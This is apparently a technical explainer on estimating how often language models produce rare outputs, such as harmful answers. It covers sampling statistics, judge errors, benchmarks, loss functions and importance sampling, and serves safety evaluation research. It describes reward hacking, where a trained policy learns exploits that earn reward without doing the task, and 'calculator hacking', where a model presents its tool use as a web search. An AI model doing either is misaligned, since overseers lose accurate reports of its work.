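# Estimating the probabilities of rare language-model outputs

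## What direct sampling can measure and where it stops

Rare-output estimation estimates how often a language model will produce a particular kind of response that is too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A failure that happens once in a million queries will therefore almost certainly be absent from the test, but will happen thousands of times a day in use.

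A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. A prompt therefore has a probability distribution over all possible answers, and the probability of any one answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 1.0 the program uses the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), which makes the output deterministic.

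A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model. A policy is the model seen as a distribution over what it does in a given situation. The event is the output or behaviour whose probability someone wants, such as "the response contains working instructions for a weapon". It must be defined precisely enough that a rule or a judge (a program or another model) can answer yes or no for any rollout. Computing the event's probability exactly would require summing the probabilities of all the responses that count as the event, and there are too many of them. Direct sampling instead means running the model *n* times and counting the rollouts that the judge marks yes.

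### The arithmetic of counting

Suppose the event has true probability *p* and *k* of the *n* rollouts show it. The estimate is *k/n*. It is right on average, and its standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For small *p*, dividing that by *p* gives a relative error of about

1/√(*np*).

Precision depends almost entirely on the expected number of hits, *np*. Getting a relative error of 10% takes about 100 hits. For an event with probability 10⁻⁶, that means 10⁸ rollouts, and the judge has to read every one. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

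| True probability | Expected hits in 10,000 rollouts | Chance of no hit at all | Rollouts for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | practically 0 | 10⁴ |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 0.005% | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 37% | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 90% | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 99% | 10⁸ |

Even when no sampled output shows the event, the sample size puts an upper bound on its probability. If the event had probability *p*, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* independent rollouts would be (1−*p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*. So 10,000 rollouts with no hits show only that the probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that a failure is rarer than one in a million takes about three million rollouts with no failures.

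A handful of hits also gives only a rough estimate. Ten hits in 10,000 rollouts give an estimate of 10⁻³. The usual exact 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) runs from the value of *p* at which ten or more hits would have a 2.5% probability to the value at which ten or fewer would. In this case it runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, so the upper end is almost four times the lower. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example in a footnote but prints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. This is a misprint for 1.8 × 10⁻³, since the printed value would put the whole interval below the estimate.

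Direct sampling with *n* samples cannot distinguish between probabilities below about 1/*n*. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the sample mean is then almost always 0, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. For a developer serving a billion queries a day, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ means a failure about every ten days, while at 10⁻²⁰ the failure will very likely never happen.

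Expected counts are also easy to mistake for probabilities. Angell and colleagues consider *n* = 10⁶ queries a day, each with a *p* = 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful output, and approximate the chance of at least one harmful output, 1 − (1−*p*)ⁿ, by *np*, which equals 1. That approximation only holds when *np* is well below 1. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

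### A large run in practice

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, a form of direct sampling at a scale few other organizations can match. The developer takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last response, has the unreleased model write a new one, and counts how often graders flag the result. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Half of its forecast rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the rates users later encountered, which is good for predictions made before release.

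As the arithmetic would suggest, OpenAI does not claim that this method can measure behaviours occurring less often than once in 200,000 messages. It warns that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a run of a million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. The threshold was higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. Before the test, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues set it at about 0.003%, or one conversation in 33,000, according to the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

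The worst forecast in that paper was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own production conversations, so that the model and the prompts both matched, and compared the result with the real rate. For the categories with the largest errors, most of the gap remained, so it came from differences between the test environment and the live product. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A confidence interval would not have revealed this problem, since it accounts only for random sampling error, and a larger sample from the wrong environment only narrows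 the interval around the wrong rate.

### What repetition turns up

Angell and colleagues tested whether the region below the floor is mostly empty, meaning that a model which refuses a harmful request refuses it every time. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five open-weight models that had been through safety training. They did not use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's training. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. A judge model scored every answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

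| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on five of 313 requests at first and on about three quarters of them after repeated sampling. Olmo-3-7B went from one failed request to 56. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe beyond about 1,000. A safety comparison based on one answer per prompt can therefore rank models in the wrong order.

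The comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of tries, so part of the rise may come from sampling at temperature 1.0 rather than from repetition. Judge errors are a bigger concern. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as failures even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. The Olmo result roughly limits how high the false-alarm rate could be. If false alarms fell evenly across requests, a rate much above 2 in 100,000 would by itself have produced more than the 17.9% that the judge found for Olmo. At that rate, false alarms could not account for most of Llama's 74.0%, though a judge may well err more often on one model's style of refusal than on another's.

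The right-hand column counts requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so it is also not a probability of harm. A request with a 10⁻⁴ chance of a harmful answer would be counted 63% of the time, and one with a 10⁻⁵ chance only 10% of the time. For each of the 82% of requests on which Olmo-3-7B never failed, the experiment gives an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ on that chance, and even this bound took more than three million rollouts per model.

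### Four different probabilities

Published work on rare outputs reports at least four quantities that could each be called "the probability that the model does X". They can differ by orders of magnitude for the same model and the same X.

Wu and Hilton study a chance over prompts. They use greedy decoding, so each prompt has exactly one output, and they draw the prompts at random from a distribution that they can write down, for instance random capital letters and punctuation after the words "He screamed:". What they want is

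Pr[*M*(*x*) = *t*], with *x* drawn from the prompt distribution,

that is, the share of prompts on which the model *M* outputs a chosen token *t*. Running the same prompt twice is pointless here. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also use greedy decoding, but their events concern the whole response, such as one that runs on to an extreme length. They generate prompts with the help of a second language model, and they caution that the resulting probabilities describe that artificial prompt distribution and are not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour. Any probability over prompts has this dependence: change the distribution and the number changes, with the model untouched.

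The elicitation probability holds one prompt fixed and puts all the randomness in the response:

*p*(*x*) = Pr[the event occurs in a response *o*], with *o* drawn from the model's distribution given *x*.

Angell and colleagues estimated this quantity, which they call query risk, by direct sampling, repeating each request 10,000 times. Their main contribution is a way to estimate it from far fewer samples. Query risk depends on the distribution over responses, so it depends on the temperature. Under greedy decoding it can only be 0 or 1.

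Elicitation probabilities differ from prompt to prompt, and their spread matters separately from their average. Imagine two models that each face the same 10,000 prompts. The first fails every time on one prompt and never on the others; the second fails on every prompt once in 10,000 tries. With one rollout per prompt, both average one failure per pass through the list. But someone who finds the first model's bad prompt can trigger the failure at will, whereas against the second no prompt is worth finding. Deployment simulation, with one new response to each sampled conversation, estimates the average and would not tell these two apart. Jones and colleagues look at the upper end of the spread instead, through the threshold *Q*(*n*) that a fraction 1/*n* of prompts exceeds. They use it to forecast the most dangerous prompt among *n*, and also the chance that at least one of *n* prompts produces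 the event when each gets one response:

1 − (1−*p*(*x*₁))(1−*p*(*x*₂))…(1−*p*(*x*ₙ)).

Estimated probabilities can vary widely even among prompts that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues asked another model for 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording to 0.19 with the worst rewording.

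All of these quantities describe a model that has finished training. The remaining quantity is the probability of a strategy under a policy that is still being trained, so estimating it requires some account of how training changes the policy.

In each step of reinforcement learning, the current policy produces several rollouts for each prompt in a batch, and a grader gives each rollout a score, called the reward. In coding tasks, the grader is often a program that runs the submitted code against tests. An update then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with better-than-average rewards more probable and the others less probable, and the learning rate controls the size of the change. The adjusted policy produces the next batch of rollouts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Only rollouts that occur get a reward, so updates don't directly change the probability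 of a strategy that never comes up, although that probability can still drift because all of the model's behavior depends on the same weights. A strategy that comes up and scores well appears more often in the next batch and is reinforced again. If the grader has a flaw, the same can happen with an exploit, a response that earns the reward without doing the task, and learning to produce exploits is called reward hacking.

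Direct sampling can measure an exploit's starting probability, which is its probability before the first update, if that probability is high enough. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on coding problems, with more than 19.3 million rollouts, or roughly 59,000 per run. If the policy stayed fixed, an exploit with a starting probability of 10⁻⁵ would appear at least once in a run of that length about 45% of the time, and one at 10⁻⁶ about 6% of the time. But training changes the policy, and Deng and colleagues found that a model that exploited the grader more often before training could take longer than one that exploited it less to reach the point where half of its rollouts were exploits. Repeated runs of the same recipe also reached that point at different steps. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has tried to follow the probability during training by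 drawing potential exploits from the policy while they are still too rare to turn up in ordinary rollouts.

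## Defining the event and testing an estimator against a known answer

Before choosing an estimation method, an evaluator has to fix what counts as the event, which prompts to draw, and who or what decides each case. Wu and Hilton write the general problem as

Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1], with *x* drawn from a distribution *D*.

Here *M* is the model and *C* is a rule that gives an output 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The rule can be complicated. For example, to turn "the model writes buggy code" into a formal event, Wu and Hilton suggest asking GPT-4 whether the code contains any bugs and counting the event if the reply ends in YES. A computer can then check every output, but the event is now whether GPT-4 reports a bug, so the estimate will include GPT-4's mistakes.

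The evaluator also has to choose *D*. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes using a red team, a group that searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves. *D* is then whatever process the team uses to produce inputs, and the probability is the chance that any given attempt succeeds. This probability is defined even if the team has never succeeded.

The same essay calls *C* a "catastrophe detector" and sets two requirements for it. It should have a reasonable chance of catching every output that people would consider a catastrophe, and it should be possible to build a useful model that almost never sets it off. ARC says it does not currently know how to build such a detector. The second requirement, which limits false alarms, gets harder to meet as the event gets rarer.

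### Judge errors at low rates

Suppose the event has true probability *p*. The judge catches a share *s* of the real events and wrongly flags a share *f* of all other responses. The rate at which it raises flags is

*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If *p* = 10⁻⁶ and a judge never misses a real event (*s* = 1) but wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 (*f* = 10⁻⁴), the measured rate *r* is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a hundred times the true rate. In ten million rollouts, the judge would flag about 10 real events and 1,000 harmless responses, so 99% of the flags would be false. If the event never happened, *r* would fall only to 1.00 × 10⁻⁴.

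Missed events distort the estimate much less than false flags do. If the judge caught only 80% of real events and made no false flags, the estimate would be 20% too low, whatever the value of *p*. False flags keep the measured rate from falling below about *f*, so even a judge that is right 99.99% of the time on harmless text would give a rate about a hundred times too high for this event.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can in principle correct the measurement with *p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). But estimating *p* = 10⁻⁶ to within 50% requires knowing *f* to within 5 × 10⁻⁷, which takes about 400 million responses already known to be harmless. With a perfect judge, direct sampling would reach the same precision with about four million rollouts.

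Checking the flags by hand is usually less work. A million rollouts would produce about 101 flags, few enough for a person to read. Reading them removes the false flags, but it can't recover events that the judge missed.

Importance sampling doesn't remove this error. It draws rollouts from a proposal distribution, in which the event is common, and multiplies each hit by a weight that corrects for the change of distribution. Angell and colleagues' estimator averages the judge's weighted verdicts, so with enough samples it converges to the judge's flag rate, 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ in the example. Small samples can hide the error. If the judge's mistakes fall on ordinary refusals, a proposal built to produce harmful answers will seldom generate those refusals, and the few it does generate will carry very large weights. Most runs will then underestimate the judge's flag rate, and an occasional run will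 greatly overestimate it.

Comparing an estimate with a larger direct sample doesn't reveal the judge's errors if the same judge scores both. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary rollouts per request, scored by the same judge. Agreement between the two is evidence that the reweighting works, but not that the flagged answers were harmful.

Wu and Hilton say that, to avoid false positives, a test for catastrophic behaviour would need a definition so demanding that a model could not meet it by accident. Such a definition helps with accidental outputs, but the judge still has to apply it correctly millions of times.

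### A benchmark without a judge

Wu and Hilton's benchmark (ICLR 2025) avoids the judge problem by using an event that a program can check exactly. The event is that a chosen token has the highest logit after a random prompt. They used three small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and Python code. Each has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, any of which can be the target.

The prompts come from eight distributions. In each of them a program draws every token independently of the others, apart from some fixed pieces.

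| Name | Prompts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| hex | hexadecimal characters | 33 |
| camel | capitalized word pieces from Python code | 33 |
| colon | Python tokens, always ending in a colon | 34 |
| if | Python tokens, always starting with "if" | 34 |
| caps | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation | 21 |
| english | English words and punctuation | 26 |
| spanish | Spanish words and word pieces | 25 |
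| icl | pairs like "A for American", then a random letter and "for" | 29 |

For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts and recorded how often each token was the model's top prediction. These frequencies are the ground truth. The researchers then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For the hex prompts, only 159 tokens qualified with the 2-layer model and 135 with the 4-layer model, so they used all of them.

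Each estimation method got about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per target. A token with probability 10⁻⁷ would appear in about one in 150 direct samples of that size. A token with probability 10⁻⁵, the top of the range, would appear in about half of them, so direct sampling still gives some information there. The budget also had to be large enough for one of the proposed methods, which recombines *n* samples into *n*² artificial ones, to reach the rarest targets. With 2¹⁶ samples, it produces a little over 4 × 10⁹, which is enough. To limit overfitting, Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the first four distributions and ran them on the last four only after fixing the details. The results were similar on both halves.

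Methods with the same budget of model calls can require different amounts of computation. The importance-sampling methods need new calls for every target token, about 17 million for 256 tokens, whereas the methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations can use one set of 65,536 calls for all of them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) added a method to the same benchmark that draws 65,536 samples from the model but takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as the fastest existing method, because it runs a long search on the stored activations.

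### What the benchmark leaves out

Tokens drawn independently do not form sentences, so even the "english" prompts are strings of unrelated words. Real prompts have structure, and a failure may depend on that structure. Wu and Hilton needed independence because one of their importance-sampling methods is only defined for independent tokens and the other is much easier to run on them. According to the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the two activation methods don't depend on how the prompts are generated and could be applied unchanged to other distributions.

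Defining the event as a single token is the larger simplification. A developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. The behaviour people worry about, such as forming and carrying out a plan, usually takes many tokens. Parulekar and Liu add that all their evidence comes from models with at most four layers, and that nobody has tested whether the error patterns persist at modern scale.

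This kind of ground truth is also hard to get for a large model writing full answers. Angell and colleagues had only 10,000 rollouts per request to check against, too few to confirm estimates as low as the 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ they gave for one request to Phi-4.

### Noise in the ground truth

The ground truth is itself estimated from 4.3 billion direct samples, so its relative error grows as the event gets rarer. Parulekar and Liu calculate a relative error of 4.8% at a probability of 10⁻⁷, 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 48% at 10⁻⁹, where only about four hits are expected. Across the three models, 1,310 of the 5,926 targets (22%) had fewer than 20 hits.

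The cut-off at 10⁻⁹ adds a bias. A token needs at least five hits to get into the benchmark. One with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would get five or more about 7% of the time. Its recorded frequency would then be more than double its true probability, so a perfect estimate would count as an underestimate.

This noise is small compared with the errors of the methods under test. On a log₁₀ scale, the references have a standard deviation of at most about 0.19. Parulekar and Liu found that the errors of the two activation methods they examined varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1, depending on the setting, which is a factor of between 4 and more than 1,000 in the estimated probability. The noise can still matter when two methods perform similarly. Under one scoring rule, Parulekar and Liu's own method led when all the targets were included, but it lost its consistent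 lead once they removed targets with fewer than 20 hits. Noise may not be the only reason, because the filter also removes the rarest events, where their method had its largest advantage.

### Scoring errors across four orders of magnitude

Squared error is a poor way to score these estimates because it depends on absolute rather than relative error. An estimate of 10⁻⁷ for an event with probability 10⁻⁹ is a hundred times too high and has a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴. An estimate of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ for an event with probability 10⁻⁵ is 10% too low, but its squared error is 10⁻¹², about a hundred times larger.

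Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability *p* to the estimate *q*:

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

It is zero when *q* = *p*. For a tenfold underestimate, *p*/*q* = 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. For a tenfold overestimate, *p*/*q* = 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. Underestimates are therefore more costly, which suits a safety test, where a missed failure is usually worse than a false alarm. (A footnote in the Alignment Research Center summary swaps *p* and *q*, which would reverse this. The paper's version is the one given here.)

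The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an estimator does best on average by reporting the expected probability. If *p* is uncertain, the expected loss from reporting *q* is E[*p*]/*q* + ln *q* plus terms that don't involve *q*. Its derivative, −E[*p*]/*q*² + 1/*q*, is zero at *q* = E[*p*]. Squared error between logarithms, a common alternative, is not proper in this sense. If an event is equally likely to have probability 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵, squared log error is minimized on average by reporting 10⁻⁷, but the expected probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶. Over a billion queries, the first figure predicts 100 failures and the second predicts 5,000.

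An estimate of zero makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite, because the loss depends on *p*/*q*. Zeros are common, since an importance-sampling run returns exactly zero if it never finds a prompt with the desired effect. Wu and Hilton therefore replace each raw estimate *x* with *ax*ᶜ + *b* before scoring it. The constant *b* keeps the result above zero, and *ax*ᶜ is a linear correction on a log scale. They choose *a*, *b* and *c* to minimize the loss, separately for each method and distribution, and score each token using values fitted to all the other tokens.

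The fit needs the true probabilities of those other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that these would generally not be available in real use, where the evaluator is trying to find them. The fit also changes what the score measures. A method whose estimates are all exactly a hundred times too low would get a perfect score after the fit, because *a* = 100 corrects them. The score therefore mostly reflects whether a method distinguishes more probable events from less probable ones, which is not enough for a developer who needs to know whether to expect one failure a day or a hundred.

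As a baseline, Wu and Hilton include the best constant guess, which assigns every token the same probability and stands in for direct sampling. Its average loss was between 2.49 and 2.62 on the three models, close to what the range of probabilities alone would predict. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a log scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the best constant would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and would have a loss of about 2.4. The best method on each model had an average loss between 1.37 and 1.65, roughly the loss from overestimating every token's probability tenfold.

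### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman loss needs no repair. With *p* the true probability and *q* the estimate, as before, it is

∫ (*t* − *p*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, from *t* = *p* to *t* = *q*.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth as *t* moves from *p* to *q*, weighted by (*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*). The weight grows as *t* approaches zero, so an underestimate, which covers smaller values of *t*, gets a larger loss than an overestimate. Raising *α* increases this difference. The small shift *ε* keeps the weight finite at *t* = 0, so an estimate of zero gets a large but finite loss. To compare events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by *p*^(*α*−2), which makes the result depend almost entirely on the ratio between estimate and truth.

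With *ε* = 0 and *α* = 2 this is the Itakura–Saito loss, and with *α* = 0 it is half the squared error. At *α* = 1.5, estimates that are *m* times too high and *m* times too low have the same loss, 2(√*m* + 1/√*m*) − 4. The table gives the loss for three values of *α*, with *ε* = 0.

| Estimate | *α* = 1.5 | *α* = 2 | *α* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 | 4,900 |
| 10 times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 | 40.5 |
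| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.62 | 0.49 |

A user can also choose *α* by deciding how many times worse a tenfold underestimate is than a tenfold overestimate, then solving numerically for the *α* that gives this ratio. At *α* = 2, the ratio is about 4.8. Parulekar and Liu suggest *α* = 1.5 for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks.

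The table shows a problem with the last of these ranges. At *α* = 3 the loss from an overestimate can never exceed 0.5, however large the error. A method that ignored the model and answered "probability 1" for every event would therefore have a loss of at most 0.5, which is the loss of a method whose estimates are all half the true probability. The loss is still proper, so the true probability remains the best answer, but real methods make errors, and at this setting a useless method could beat a fairly accurate one.

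The loss from a zero estimate depends heavily on *ε*. Parulekar and Liu use *ε* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹² for the symmetric setting, which gives a zero estimate a loss of about 30 if the event's true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. A few zeros can therefore dominate an average. When Parulekar and Liu varied *ε* over four orders of magnitude, their main comparisons between methods that rarely return zero held across almost the whole range. The losses of the importance-sampling methods, which often return zero, fell steeply as *ε* grew.

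Changing the scoring rule changed which methods looked best. Importance sampling beat activation extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's tests, which applied the repair. Under the new loss, without the repair, the activation methods did much better than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in one of the activation methods, which accounts for some of its improvement. They compared two activation methods. Their own did better at *α* = 1.5 in two of the three models, and the older one, which tends to overestimate, did better at *α* = 2.

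Another parameter, *γ*, multiplies each event's loss by *p*^(−*γ*), so at *γ* = 1 an event ten times rarer gets ten times the weight. This puts the most weight on the rarest events, whose reference probabilities are also the noisiest.

### Holding out the rarest known data

In most real cases, nobody knows the true probability of events as rare as the ones that matter. An evaluator can still test a method by withholding data on the rarest events that direct sampling can measure, then comparing the method's predictions with the measured probabilities.

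Suppose a developer can run ten million rollouts. Events of probability 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ should occur about 100 times and 10 times, so the developer can measure their probabilities to within about 10% and 32%. To test an estimator, the developer gives it only 100,000 of the rollouts, two orders of magnitude fewer, in which the expected counts are 1 and 0.1. The developer then compares its estimates with the frequencies in the full sample.

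The check works best with a series of related, increasingly rare events, such as responses longer than 2,000 tokens, then longer than 4,000. The errors then show whether the method gets worse as the events get rarer. A constant tenfold overestimate is easy to correct, but one that grows from twofold to tenfold over the hidden range will probably keep growing beyond it. The judge's mistakes also affect the check, because the same judge supplies the hidden counts.

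Wu and Hilton did something similar when they tuned their importance-sampling methods. They chose a setting for each method on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, then tested it on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They think tuning on more and rarer tokens would probably have improved the results moderately. Parulekar and Liu also used the 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ range to choose the main components of their method, because direct sampling can measure those probabilities with modest compute.

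A method that does well on the more common events can do poorly on the rarest, as Parulekar and Liu's results show. With the 2-layer model and *α* = 1.5, the older activation method had an average loss of 14.9 on targets with at least 2,000 hits in the ground truth (probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷), compared with 89.2 for the new method. On targets with fewer than 20 hits the order reversed, with 108.0 for the older method and 18.5 for the new one. The 4-layer model showed the same reversal. Choosing a method by its results on the more common events would have meant choosing the one that did five to six times worse on the rarest.

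## Importance sampling, with rare prompts as the first case

Direct sampling uses almost all its compute on rollouts in which the rare event doesn't happen. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from a proposal distribution instead. Rare prompts are the easiest case to start with. Under greedy decoding, which Wu and Hilton's benchmark uses, the prompt alone determines whether the event happens, and a program can calculate the exact probability of any prompt.

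### The identity and its variance

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of prompt *x* under the target distribution, the one for which someone wants the answer. Let *A* be the set of prompts that produce the event, and let *P* be the event's probability (written *p* in the earlier sections). Then *P* is the sum of *p*(*x*) over all *x* in *A*. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*), the prompt's probability under the proposal distribution, changes nothing:

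*P* = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)], summed over *x* in *A*.

The right-hand side is an average over prompts drawn from *q*. A prompt in *A* contributes its importance weight, *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and any other prompt contributes 0. To estimate this average, the evaluator draws *n* prompts from *q*, runs the model on each, adds up the weights of those in *A* and divides by *n*.

The estimate is correct on average for any proposal *q* that gives some probability to every prompt in *A* that the target distribution can produce. If *q* gives zero probability to some of those prompts, the estimate leaves out their share of *P*, however many samples are drawn. The probabilities *q* gives to prompts outside *A* don't affect the average.

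The variance of the estimate is

(1/*n*) · (Σ *p*(*x*)*w*(*x*) − *P*²), summed over *x* in *A*.

The variance is smallest when *q* is the target distribution restricted to the event *A*, so that *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*P* inside *A* and 0 outside. Every weight then equals *P*, and a single sample gives the exact answer. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) calls this the zero-variance distribution. Its formula contains *P*. The course notes *Monte Carlo Integration and Variance Reduction* point out that anyone who could normalize the ideal proposal could already calculate the answer. An evaluator can draw from it without knowing *P* by sampling from the target and keeping only the hits, but each hit then takes 1/*P* draws on average, the same as in direct sampling.

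A proposal can be far from ideal and still greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁶, the proposal produces the event on a tenth of its draws, and all the hits have the same weight, which must then be 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. A run of 1,000 draws gives about 100 hits, and the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. The number of hits varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5, so the relative error is about 9.5%. Direct sampling would need about 1.1 × 10⁸ rollouts for the same precision.

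### Effective sample size and the largest weight

Equal weights are the favourable case. Keep the true probability at 10⁻⁶, but suppose half of it lies in prompts that the proposal produces easily, on a tenth of its draws, and the other half in prompts that it produces once in 10,000 draws. The easy hits have a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the hard ones a weight of 5 × 10⁻³, a thousand times more. A run of 1,000 draws will usually look like one of these:

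| | No hard hit (90% of runs) | One hard hit (9% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hits | about 100 | about 101 |
| Estimate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Effective sample size | 100 | 1.2 |
| Share of the largest weight | 1% | 91% |

The estimates are right on average, but nine runs in ten give half the true value, and most of the others give more than five times the true value.

The last two rows are the standard diagnostics. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted hits that would be as informative as the hits in the run. It equals (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², summed over the hits. In the course notes, the formula is *n*/(1 + Var(*w*)), with the weights scaled to average 1, and both versions give 100 in the equal-weight example. If the effective sample size is far below the number of hits, a few hits dominate the estimate. The other diagnostic, the largest weight divided by the sum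 of all the weights, measures that dominance more directly.

Both diagnostics detect the problem when a run contains a hard hit, but they show no problem on the more common run that has none. The estimated variance has the same weakness, because the estimated relative variance is exactly 1/(effective sample size) − 1/*n*. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a general result: for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will very probably be below the tolerance, and this size is the same however badly the proposal fits the target. Their bound on this size is enormous (about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the theorem only shows that the test is unsound in principle. They say that versions of the test that rescale the weights may fail in the same way, but they have no proof.

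They suggest averaging the largest-weight share over many repeated runs, and accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. In the example above, the average is about 9% because the runs with a hard hit raise it, so the test correctly rejects a sample size of 1,000. But the test can also accept a sample size that is too small, as their counterexample shows. The proposal is uniform over *N* points, and the target puts slightly more than half its probability on one of them. Until the number of draws approaches *N*, a run will almost certainly miss that point. The draws then all have the same weight, so the largest share is tiny, but the estimate of the total probability is about one half when the true value is 1.

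### How many samples a proposal needs

The required number of samples depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. For a rare event, Chatterjee and Diaconis take the divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one:

*L* = the average of ln(*w*(*x*)/*P*), over prompts *x* drawn from the target restricted to *A*.

Under their theorem, estimating with small relative error takes about exp(*L*) samples. With far fewer samples, the estimate will probably be too low. The result is sharp when ln *w* varies little across the event. If ln *w* typically varies by *s*, the threshold is known only to within a factor of about exp(*s*) in either direction.

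Direct sampling is the special case where *q* is the target. All the weights are then 1, so *L* is ln(1/*P*) and exp(*L*) is 1/*P*. In the equal-weight example, *w*/*P* is 10 for every hit, so the threshold is 10 draws. An estimate starts to be possible at that threshold, but reducing the error to 10% takes about a hundred times as many draws.

Their coin-tossing example shows how much a good proposal can reduce the number of samples needed. The event is 90 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the proposal is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The 2015 text gives a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ and a required sample size of about 10²⁸, but both figures are wrong. Direct calculation gives a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ and an exp(*L*) of about 5. A 10% error takes around 500 draws from the biased coin, compared with more than 10¹⁸ by direct sampling.

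The threshold grows exponentially with the total divergence, so a long prompt leaves very little room for error in the proposal at each position. If a prompt has 30 independent tokens and the proposal has a divergence of 0.1 at each position, the total is 3 and the threshold is about 20 draws. If the divergence is 0.5 at each position, the total is 15 and the threshold is more than three million draws.

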